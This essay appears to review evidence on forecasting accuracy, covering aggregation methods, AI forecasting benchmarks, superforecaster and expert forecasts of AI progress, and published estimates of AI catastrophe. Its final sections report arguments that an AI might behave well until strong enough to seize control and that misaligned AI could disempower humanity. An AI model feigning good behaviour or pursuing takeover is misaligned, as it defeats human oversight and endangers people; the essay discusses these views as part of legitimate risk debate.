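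Baron and colleagues chose *a* using the same questions on which they report the scores, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. Leaving out one question at a time barely changed *a*, but last year's value may not suit next year's questions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* cites this freedom to choose *a* as a reason for scepticism. In later research, Baron and colleagues found cases where the best *a* was below 1, presumably because the individual forecasts were much too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) studies when a pooled forecast needs to be made less extreme.

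The formula can also move forecasts of uncommon events in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate is 10% and two calibrated forecasters with independent evidence both say 30%. Each has found something that makes the event much more likely, so combining their evidence gives about 62%. With a = 2, the formula instead lowers 30% to 16%, because it moves forecasts away from 50%, while the argument justifies moving them away from the base rate.

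### Bias, information and noise

Averaging forecasts combines the forecasters' information, but it also cancels some of their individual errors. To separate these effects, Satopää and colleagues divide a forecaster's performance into *information*, *bias* and *noise*. They illustrate the three with a forecaster who gives the probability that a fair coin tossed twice will land heads both times. With no evidence, she should say 25%. If she sees the first toss, she should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation reflects information. If she hasn't seen a toss but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she says 36%, which is bias. If she mistakes an unrelated coin's toss for the first toss, she also says 50% or 0%, but this variation is noise because that coin doesn't affect the outcome.

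For real events, the model assumes a hidden quantity Z\* that sums up everything relevant, past and future. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster forms an impression Z, and

- bias is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z\*;
- information is Cov(Z, Z\*), which runs from 0 to 1;
- noise is Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*).

Both quantities follow normal distributions, and Z\* has a variance of 1. Forecasters in the model are unaware of their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them. The effect of changing one part depends on the other two, so Satopää and colleagues average each part's effect over all six orders in which the three could change. The table gives each improvement as a percentage of the weaker group's expected Brier score under the model.

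| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained individuals against untrained ones | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained teams against trained individuals | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |

About half of the superforecasters' advantage over trained teams came from less noise, which is variation in forecasts that has no basis in evidence. Another 30% came from less bias and 19% from more information. Noise tends to make people overconfident because it spreads their forecasts out without helping them distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. Superforecasters had an information level of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the trained teams. The gap between 0.60 and 1 is partly due to things that nobody could have known 30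 days ahead.

The split depends on the model, because anything random that the model fails to describe may count as noise. Allowing the groups to have different amounts of information also hardly improved its predictions on new data. But other evidence suggests that access to information is not enough. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a statement that the project beat a prediction market of professional analysts who had classified information by 25 or 30%. AI Impacts takes this to mean a lower Brier score.

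The model also helps explain how individuals can be overconfident while their average is underconfident. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in a second paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also make better use of the different information people hold.

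### Time, updating and distance

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made in the same tournament, covering 199 events over two years. How long people deliberated and how often they updated their forecasts were among the main predictors of accuracy. Most people updated little, and the average was 1.6 forecasts per question. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found that accurate forecasters tend to revise their forecasts in small, frequent steps.

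These results don't establish how much an extra hour would help a given person. The volunteers decided how much work to do, and those who did more may already have been keener or better informed. The evidence on training is somewhat stronger, because the researchers assigned it at random. According to Scientific American, training led people to make smaller and more frequent updates and also made them more accurate. But it taught them several things, such as looking up base rates, so the change in updating may not have caused the improvement.

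Satopää and colleagues followed the last 60 days of each question and found that skill mattered less as the end approached. Trained teams' lead over individuals shrank, and so did superforecasters' lead over trained teams. In roughly the last ten days, superforecasters were more biased than the ordinary teams because their average forecast fell below the rate at which changes happened. The researchers suspect that some superforecasters were gambling on forecasts of 0% to climb the rankings.

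"Days to resolution" can sometimes be known only in hindsight, because a question closes early if its event happens early. The analysis also covers only questions open for 180 days or less. For longer periods, the evidence is older and less encouraging. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which Philip Tetlock asked professionals in 1988 about events up to five years ahead, such as a nonviolent end to apartheid. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance.

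### Varying the effort of an AI forecaster

An AI model can forecast the same question twice, once with research and once without, and have no memory of the first attempt, which a person can't do. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called BTF-2 for such comparisons. It has 1,417 questions from October 2025 about matters such as regulation, markets, diplomacy and court cases, all settled by the end of that December. For each question, the researchers saved about 10,000 web pages before the outcome was known. The models' training data ended before October 2025 and they could search only the saved pages, so they couldn't look up the answers even though the events had already happened.

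Each AI agent could search and read in up to ten rounds, and typically took five or six minutes and read 5 to 20 pages in full. The best single agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the results when the researchers varied the amount or kind of work. The last two rows leave out 50 questions with technical problems.

| Change | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
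| Opus 4.6 does its own research instead of using prepared summaries | 0.153 | 0.131 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro does its own research instead of using the summaries | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| Opus 4.6, doing its own research, gets a long prompt of forecasting advice | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the summaries, gets the long prompt | 0.141 | 0.129 |
| The mean of four agents replaces Opus 4.6 alone | 0.130 | 0.125 |
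| A purpose-built forecaster replaces Opus 4.6 alone | 0.130 | 0.119 |

More work helped only when it supplied something the model lacked. Opus found evidence that was missing from the summaries, but Gemini did no better with its own research than with someone else's. Advice helped Gemini and made no difference to Opus.

The purpose-built forecaster cost $1.68 per question, about three times as much as the Opus agent. Liptay and colleagues list several ways to improve accuracy, including averaging repeated runs, using forecasts for related questions and correcting for past miscalibration, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of effort. They also warn that they may have fitted the forecaster too closely to these questions. If the improvement of 0.011 is real, the Opus agent's typical gap was at least 10 points. Across the improvement's 95% confidence interval, 0.006 to 0.017, that minimum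 ranges from about 8 to 13 points. Both forecasters searched the same saved pages, so much of this gap must come from how they searched and reasoned.

A better forecast wasn't always a more confident one. The Opus agent gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling bill that had been stalled all year. The better forecaster gave 70%, because Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit and the government would want an achievement to present. Opus had run 17 searches on the bill's number and procedural status and none on the summit. The bill passed. Opus also gave a 72% chance that Nigerian university lecturers would call a new strike, while the better forecaster gave 30%, and no qualifying strike took place. In both cases, the better forecaster was about as far from 50% as Opus was, but on the other side. Liptay and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate serious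 mistakes, so they aren't typical. The researchers also mention cases where an agent made a good forecast and then changed it to a more conservative number.

A cleaner test of effort comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which in early 2026 ran eight AI models in two versions each, with the same instructions but different amounts of reasoning before answering. The version that reasoned more scored better in all eight pairs. The chance of that would be 1 in 256 if extra reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, but they weren't fully independent because all the models answered the same questions. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, extra reasoning raised the average score from 4.6 to 11.3, which means giving roughly 7% more probability to what actually happened.

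### AI against skilled humans in 2026

By mid-2026, neither of two major comparisons found a reliable difference in accuracy between the best AI systems and the best human forecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. A test of the hypothesis that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't establish it.

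In Metaculus's Spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, which ran from January to April, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of ten leading bots by 1.25 points per question, equivalent to giving about 1% more probability to what happened. The confidence interval ranged from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots, so the result is also consistent with no difference between the teams. Individually, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professional team won by 20 points.

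ForecastBench and FutureEval use different kinds of questions. ForecastBench uses only yes-or-no questions. Software generates about half of them from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. AI systems are well suited to looking up a series and working out how often it rises, and they matched superforecasters on the software-generated questions in May, before they did so on the market questions. FutureEval's questions for professionals included 63 with yes-or-no answers, 27 about quantities and 9 with several options. The bots did best on quantities, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, though the samples were small.

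The human comparisons differ too. The professionals in FutureEval answered the same 99 questions as the bots at about the same time. ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, before the July results came out. It quoted a superforecaster who pointed out that if enough AI systems try, one will eventually pass the benchmark by luck. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also says that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

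### How large could the remaining gap be?

Comparing forecasters gives no minimum for the best one's gap from the true probabilities, but its Brier score gives a maximum. The average squared gap can't exceed that score, because p(1 − p) can't be negative. The purpose-built forecaster scored 0.119, so its typical gap was at most about 34 points. The gap was zero if its probabilities equalled the true ones, and the full 34 points if every outcome was already fixed when the questions opened. Like the mechanic's list of failures, its record fits both possibilities. By Murphy's decomposition, its resolution accounted for about 41% of the uncertainty in the outcomes, and a better forecaster might have removed all, some or none of the rest.

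Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 45% of the questions, all eight forecasts gave the actual outcome a probability below 50%. The researchers give three possible reasons: the saved pages lacked the crucial information, the question was too hard for the agent, or something unlikely happened. Repeating the forecast doesn't show which reason applies.

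A high failure rate on individual questions can therefore look worse than it is. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) used 287 questions to test agents built on eight leading AI models, and reports that the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50% on about a quarter of the questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 75% would also do worse than 50% on a quarter of questions, the ones where the event doesn't happen.

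Baron and colleagues propose estimating the best possible judgment by finding the best method of collecting and combining experts' forecasts. They expect good methods and good judges to come close to it, and they treat the remaining uncertainty as irreducible. But a better forecast would show that some of that uncertainty was reducible. Liptay and colleagues' purpose-built forecaster, for example, outperformed the Opus agent on questions where the Opus agent had been the best single agent.

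## What do settled forecasts about AI show about the gap?

Forecasts about the progress of AI are harder to learn from than forecasts about elections or interest rates. Fewer have been settled, and those that have tend to be right or wrong together, because they depend on how fast the same few models improve.

One well-documented set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments and spent four months discussing them, but neither group persuaded the other much, so their disagreement wasn't simply due to not having heard the other side.

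### The tournament's results so far

The tournament had 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of them were known. Three of these concerned AI models' scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

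| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were further off on both climate measures, so a general rule of expecting more technological change would have improved the AI forecasts but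 worsened the climate ones.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat predicting no change, and no evidence that they beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-run risks.

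### Four surprises with one cause

If a forecaster gives an event a 9% chance and it happens, that doesn't prove her wrong, but it is evidence in favour of any forecast that gave the event a higher probability. The ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of that evidence. On MATH, the result favours the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by only 2.3 to 1.

If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and together they would favour the experts' numbers by about 65 to 1. Someone who started with even odds between the two sets would then be 98% sure that the experts' set was better.

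But the outcomes weren't independent, because faster progress in language models made all four more likely. At the other extreme, suppose AI could have won Olympiad gold by July 2025 only if it also reached the three test scores. The probability of all four outcomes is then the probability of the gold medal, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The ratio falls to 3.7 to 1, and someone who started with even odds ends up 79% sure. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, but I see no way to work it out from the forecasts, because participants gave a probability for each outcome and not for the combination.

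The dependence between questions also affects how we judge whether either group was calibrated. Three of the questions were about scores and one was about a date, so each figure in the table is presumably the probability of a result at least as high, or as early, as the real one. A calibrated forecaster's figure should be 20% or less on about a fifth of such questions. All four of the superforecasters' figures were that low. For a calibrated forecaster, the chance of this is about 1 in 600 if the questions are independent, but it could be as high as 20% if the outcomes are correlated. The experts' highest figure was 43.5%, and the chance of all four figures being that low is between 3.6% and 43.5%. The results are therefore some evidence that the superforecasters were not calibrated, but they are quite compatible with the experts being calibrated.

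We also can't use the scores to put a minimum on the superforecasters' gap, the way we could with the geopolitical tournaments. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the four figures give Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. The earlier formula would turn that difference into a typical gap of at least 49 points. But the formula relies on luck averaging out over many questions, and these four share a common cause, so they are closer to a single question than to four separate ones.

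### Too low, too narrow or too moderate

The superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% on these questions, about 40 points below 50%, so they were fairly confident in the wrong direction. Someone who had answered 50% on all four would have scored 0.25 and beaten both groups, but doing the same on the tournament's many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen would have hurt their score.

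In a 2025 retrospective on forecasts about AI, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found that his respondents were overconfident. This is compatible with the finding that forecasters underestimated AI, because a single forecast can be both overconfident and too low. Suppose a forecaster expects a model to score 60 on a test in two years, and is 80% sure the score will be between 50 and 70. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, she gives a score of 80 or more a probability of about 0.5%. Doubling the width of her range raises this to 10%. Keeping the original width but moving the centre up to 75 raises it to 26%.

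Widening the range makes her less confident about whether the score will reach 80, but however wide she makes it, her probability that it will is still below 50%. She has to move the centre of the range up before she thinks a score of 80 is likely. So telling forecasters that they are overconfident about AI gives them a reason to widen their forecasts, but not by itself a reason to expect faster progress.

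Looking at several surprises together can help us tell whether a forecaster's ranges were too narrow or their centres too low, which we can't tell from a single surprise. If the ranges are too narrow, results will fall outside them on both sides, whereas if the centres are too low, results will mostly come in high. The tournament's errors ran in both directions across subjects, which fits ranges that were too narrow. The four AI results all came in high, which fits centres that were too low, but one unexpectedly fast period could have produced all four even if the centres were reasonable in 2022.

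A forecast that is too moderate can still be perfectly calibrated, like the mechanic's 32% for every pump. To detect this fault, we would need to find events with middling forecasts that a better-placed forecaster could have sorted into likely and unlikely ones. Surprises among events that forecasters thought unlikely don't reveal it.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

A forecast from 2025 comes closer to that case. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts from industry, academia and policy for forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 members and their first forecasts. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute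 offered $1 million each in 2000. By the time of the survey, mathematicians had solved one.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The table compares their median answers with those of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The last column gives a simple base rate, which is the probability that anyone, human or machine, would solve one of the problems by each date if solutions kept arriving at a rate of one every 25 years.

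| By the end of | Median expert | Mayland | Base rate for anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% | 9% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% | 19% |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% | 46% |

For the two nearer dates, the median expert was within about one percentage point of this base rate. The panel was still somewhat optimistic about AI, since its question excluded solutions by unaided humans. The base rate also depends on when we start counting. Mayland points out that the problems were on average about a century old by 2025, and counting from their origins lowers the figure for 2030 from 19% to about 4%.

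On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the agents found a case in which part of the fluid begins to flow infinitely fast. In November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI had helped solve two of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems within 15 months of the survey.

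Even the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs may not settle the panel's question for 2027. The terms require credible reports from the Clay Institute that a solution was found by AI or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. If AI only helped, most of a group of five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. Mayland noticed that under the institute's rules, a problem isn't considered solved until at least two years after publication. On that reading, a solution had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, so he forecast 2%. The Navier–Stokes proof could count in late 2028 at the earliest, and the only earlier prize took more than seven years.

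So a forecaster who had foreseen the proof and said 90% for 2027 could receive a Brier score of 0.81, while Mayland's would be 0.0004. A low probability for 2027 may reflect doubts about AI or a careful reading of the rules. The forecast for 2030 is more informative about AI because it allowed for any solution published by the end of 2028.

A single success can't establish that 20% was too low for 2030, but the way it happened adds some evidence. AI proved results across many areas of mathematics over the summer. OpenAI's agents then solved Navier–Stokes in September, and Anthropic's Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis less than eleven weeks later. Once models were this capable, success didn't depend on one lucky discovery. But most of the uncertainty in 2025 was probably about how soon such models would arrive, and the September and November proofs together are only one observation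 of that.

The panel also disagreed widely. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the top tenth gave 95% or more and the bottom tenth gave 10% or less. Some panellists had made confident forecasts, which the median does not show, but their colleagues had no agreed way to tell which of them to believe.

The panel's other forecasts have the same problem. On the questions that asked for ranges, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to experts' uncertainty about their own answers and 51% to disagreement between experts. A typical expert's range was therefore only about 70% as wide as the spread of opinion across the whole panel. An expert with no reason to think she was better informed than her colleagues should probably have given a wider range.

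### How the panel's views moved

Progress also soon outpaced some forecasts in LEAP's later surveys. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But the test is a crude measure. A reader noted that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

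In their first survey and again in April and May 2026, panel members estimated how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They used a scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) found that among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level. The two groups' averages moved closer together because the superforecasters' rose more.

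Despite its title, the publication gives no earlier forecast for the date of artificial general intelligence, so it can't show how much the forecast had changed. The panel's definition was a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did agree by then, the experts' median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

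The survey also asked about a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The measure is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

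### Was a better forecast achievable?

A poor result reveals a gap in the forecaster's method only if another method available at the time would have done better. The 2022 tournament doesn't establish that trend extrapolation, the obvious candidate, would have predicted the AI scores. Extrapolation beat individual participants there, but that was over all 38 questions, many of them about things that change slowly.

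It also leaves open which trend to extend. METR's time horizons had doubled about every seven months over the long run and about every four months more recently. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, the slower rate gives about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, matching the median expert's forecast, and the faster rate gives about 6.4 hours. Choosing the faster trend after seeing the May result would be like choosing "always composite" after factoring the licence plate. A fair test would set the rule for choosing a trend before the results are known and apply it to many measures.

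The tournament's participants had one specific warning that their forecasts might be too low. Forecasters had already made predictions for MATH and MMLU in 2021, and the statistician Jacob Steinhardt scored the first year's predictions in mid-2022, around the time the tournament began. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he recalls that progress had landed in the far right tail of their forecasts, and that he and other experts had underestimated it too. A participant who knew this had a reason to raise her forecasts for the same two tests. But the wider record was mixed, as Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 settled AI questions from July 2021 that found weak, inconclusive evidence of bias towards predicting faster progress. The case for an upward correction was stronger by late 2025, because the institute had published the tournament's results that September.

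For the Millennium question, some useful evidence was public but hard to interpret. Many panellists with high forecasts cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Reporters later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. One panellist with a low forecast cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems. Hassabis was nearly right about the timing, although a rival company succeeded first. Mayland gave Hassabis's statement more weight than any other evidence and forecast 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median.

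The mathematics itself contained better evidence. Both AI teams racing towards the Navier–Stokes result relied heavily on a method that Luis Martínez-Zoroa pioneered in his 2021 doctoral dissertation and developed with Diego Córdoba. By 2023 the pair had used it to produce a similar breakdown in a simpler set of equations. The remaining difficulty was that the force acting on the fluid was too irregular. A panellist who knew this work could have seen that one of the six problems was closer to a solution than its age suggested. Few panellists would have known about it, because most specialists were pursuing a different, computer-based approach.

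The forecasts that have settled early are also a biased sample. If progress is fast, a forecast that AI will probably not reach a milestone before 2030 can be proved wrong in 2026, but a forecast that AI probably will reach it can't be proved wrong until 2030, however slow progress is. The forecasts about the coding score, the time horizon, the Millennium problems and the Olympiad medal are all of the kind that fast progress settles early. The tournament's three test scores avoid this bias because their dates were fixed, and they were also higher than forecast.

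The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does affirm it, that result alone would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. It would add less than that to the evidence from 2025, because a few more years of fast progress would explain it as well as the earlier results.

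## How confident should one be about the long-run outcome of AI?

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert put it at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

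Individuals' estimates cover nearly the whole scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are close to the top. Ben Garfinkel reports Yudkowsky's view in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), and Soares, writing as So8res, gives his own in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is much more optimistic, and Max Harms, also of MIRI, quotes and criticises his estimate. The forecaster Nuño Sempere and Scott Alexander fall in between, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) and *My AI Opinions* (2026) respectively.

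| Date | Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Median AI expert | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 | Median superforecaster | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky | Misaligned AI kills everyone | Nearly 100% |
| July 2022 | Soares | Misaligned AI ruins the future in our lifetimes | Over 90% |
| January 2023 | Sempere | Existential catastrophe from AI | About 10% |
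| 2025 | Bentham's Bulldog | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers humanity, at any date | 2.6% |
| 2026 | Alexander | "Doom" | 20% |

"Misaligned" means the AI pursues goals that conflict with ours. These people chose to publish their numbers, so they aren't a sample of expert opinion, and they weren't all forecasting the same event. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, gives a separate 8% to people misusing AI.

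Alexander thinks the risk is a few points above 20% if there is no international AI pause, and a few points below 20% once he allows for the possibility of one. He rounds both to 20%, partly because people complain about figures like 18%. He admits that he may be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

### Reasons to avoid the extremes

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) that people who forecast unprecedented events should allow for flaws they can't identify in their picture of the world. He calls this uncertainty Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. Someone who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might still put the chance at 10%, 20% or 30%, because failing to imagine something is weak evidence that it won't happen.

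Ngo describes three ways a question about the distant future can go wrong. First, the question may be ambiguous. A person who asked a century ago whether humans would be extinct in 1,000 years probably had no view on whether a world of digital people would count as extinction. Second, the question may be confused, like "how heavy is phlogiston?" Third, the forecaster may be unable to conceive of the true answer. Someone who was asked 200 years ago to name the fastest-moving science of 2023 could have spread their credence over every science they knew or could imagine and probably still have missed computer science.

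Ngo suggests reporting a claim as X% true, Y% false and Z% Knightian uncertainty. In practice, people often add Z to "false" for whichever claim they think has the burden of proof, which he concedes is unprincipled. Suppose a forecaster rates the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe as 45% true, 15% false and 40% Knightian uncertainty. If she thinks the pessimists have the burden of proof, she will report a 45% chance of catastrophe. If she thinks the optimists have it, she will report a 15% chance of safety, which sounds like an 85% chance of catastrophe.

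To turn the three figures into a single credence, she needs a fallback probability. If it is 5%, her credence in catastrophe is 47%, and if it is 90%, her credence is 81%. Commenters on Ngo's post objected that doubting a pessimistic model is reassuring only if there is something reassuring to fall back on. One said his doubts made him more pessimistic, because it seems hard to make AI safe if we can't predict its basic properties.

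Another commenter wanted forecasters to list the conditions under which their models would fail, instead of making a general allowance for the unknown. Ngo replied that he meant a deeper kind of doubt, such as whether a concept like "bootstrapping" (an AI using its abilities to become more capable) will turn out to be meaningful. His main purpose was to improve conversations. If a pessimist says "I see very few ways for us to survive" instead of "90%", listeners can discuss the reasons without first agreeing on how much to allow for the unknown.

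Sempere isn't sure which early worries about AI risk still apply, because many of the original arguments were about systems quite unlike today's. One such worry is that an AI would behave well until it was strong enough to take control. He accepts that an arbitrarily intelligent system would be very dangerous, but he doesn't think much follows from this about the next few decades, because the same dangers may appear earlier in milder forms that people can deal with.

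He compares this with the argument for taxing the value of land, which holds that the tax won't distort anyone's decisions because nobody can produce more land. The difficulty appears when someone has to measure the value of a site separately from whatever its owner has built there. An argument about AI may likewise contain several steps that seem sound until someone tries to apply them.

Sempere also thinks that the arguments people hear are a biased selection. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no comparable community has spent as long looking for counterarguments. People who find the idea absurd usually work on something else. One of his fellow forecasters compares this with Christian apologetics, where professional defenders know every standard objection and most doubters have never studied the replies. The same forecaster points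 out that defenders of evolution, who were right, had a similar advantage over creationists. So a one-sided debate is a reason to give less weight to who seems to be winning, but it doesn't show what the right probability is.

According to Sempere, the higher someone's probability is, the more unknown unknowns should move it towards 50%. He nevertheless gives about a 10% chance of doom, far from 50%, and a 40% chance that advanced power-seeking AI will be possible and affordable by 2070. His method for combining a model with doubts about it requires a fallback probability, which is the chance of catastrophe if the model is wrong.

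A field with no settled theory can sometimes support a probability of 1% or 99%, though people who make a broader version of this argument deny it. We have no settled theory of alien visitors, but we can still be more than 99% sure that none will land next year. Moving between middling probabilities also takes less evidence than one might think. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, while going from 0.01% to 1% multiplies them by 101. Someone who thinks the evidence could justify 10% for an outlandish claim therefore can't rule out 90% just because it is a bigger number.

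### The case for being confident of disaster

Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that we can sometimes predict an outcome without being able to predict the path to it. For example, a beginner who plays a top chess program can't predict its moves, but can be almost certain of losing. The book's online supplement discusses this distinction under the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls" in *Resources for Introduction*.

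The book's main claim is that everyone would die if anyone used modern methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans. Harms explains that the book's authors consider this an easy call, but don't think it is easy to say whether anyone will build superintelligence soon. A person could therefore accept the conditional claim and still give a much lower probability to extinction this century.

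Yudkowsky had earlier defended antipredictions in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* This is his term for claims that sound specific but only deny that something will hit a small target. His example is that if we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humour. He considers humour rare among all possible minds, so this prediction is less bold than it sounds. He would likewise say that "AI won't share our values" only denies an unlikely coincidence.

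How likely an AI is to have human values depends on how it is made. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds might well be extremely unlikely to have them. But companies train AI systems on human writing and then reward behaviour that people like. This training doesn't guarantee good values, though it means we can't work out their probability by counting possible minds.

MIRI researchers also argue that there are many routes to disaster. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists several advantages that AI could have over humans, including speed and mathematical ability, and says that many of them would be enough on their own for it to outperform us quickly. Soares similarly thinks that survival requires many things to go right. At least one leading developer must have enough time to make its system safe. Researchers must spot every lethal problem early enough to solve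 it, and managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure. The developer must also avoid leaking the technology to less careful rivals.

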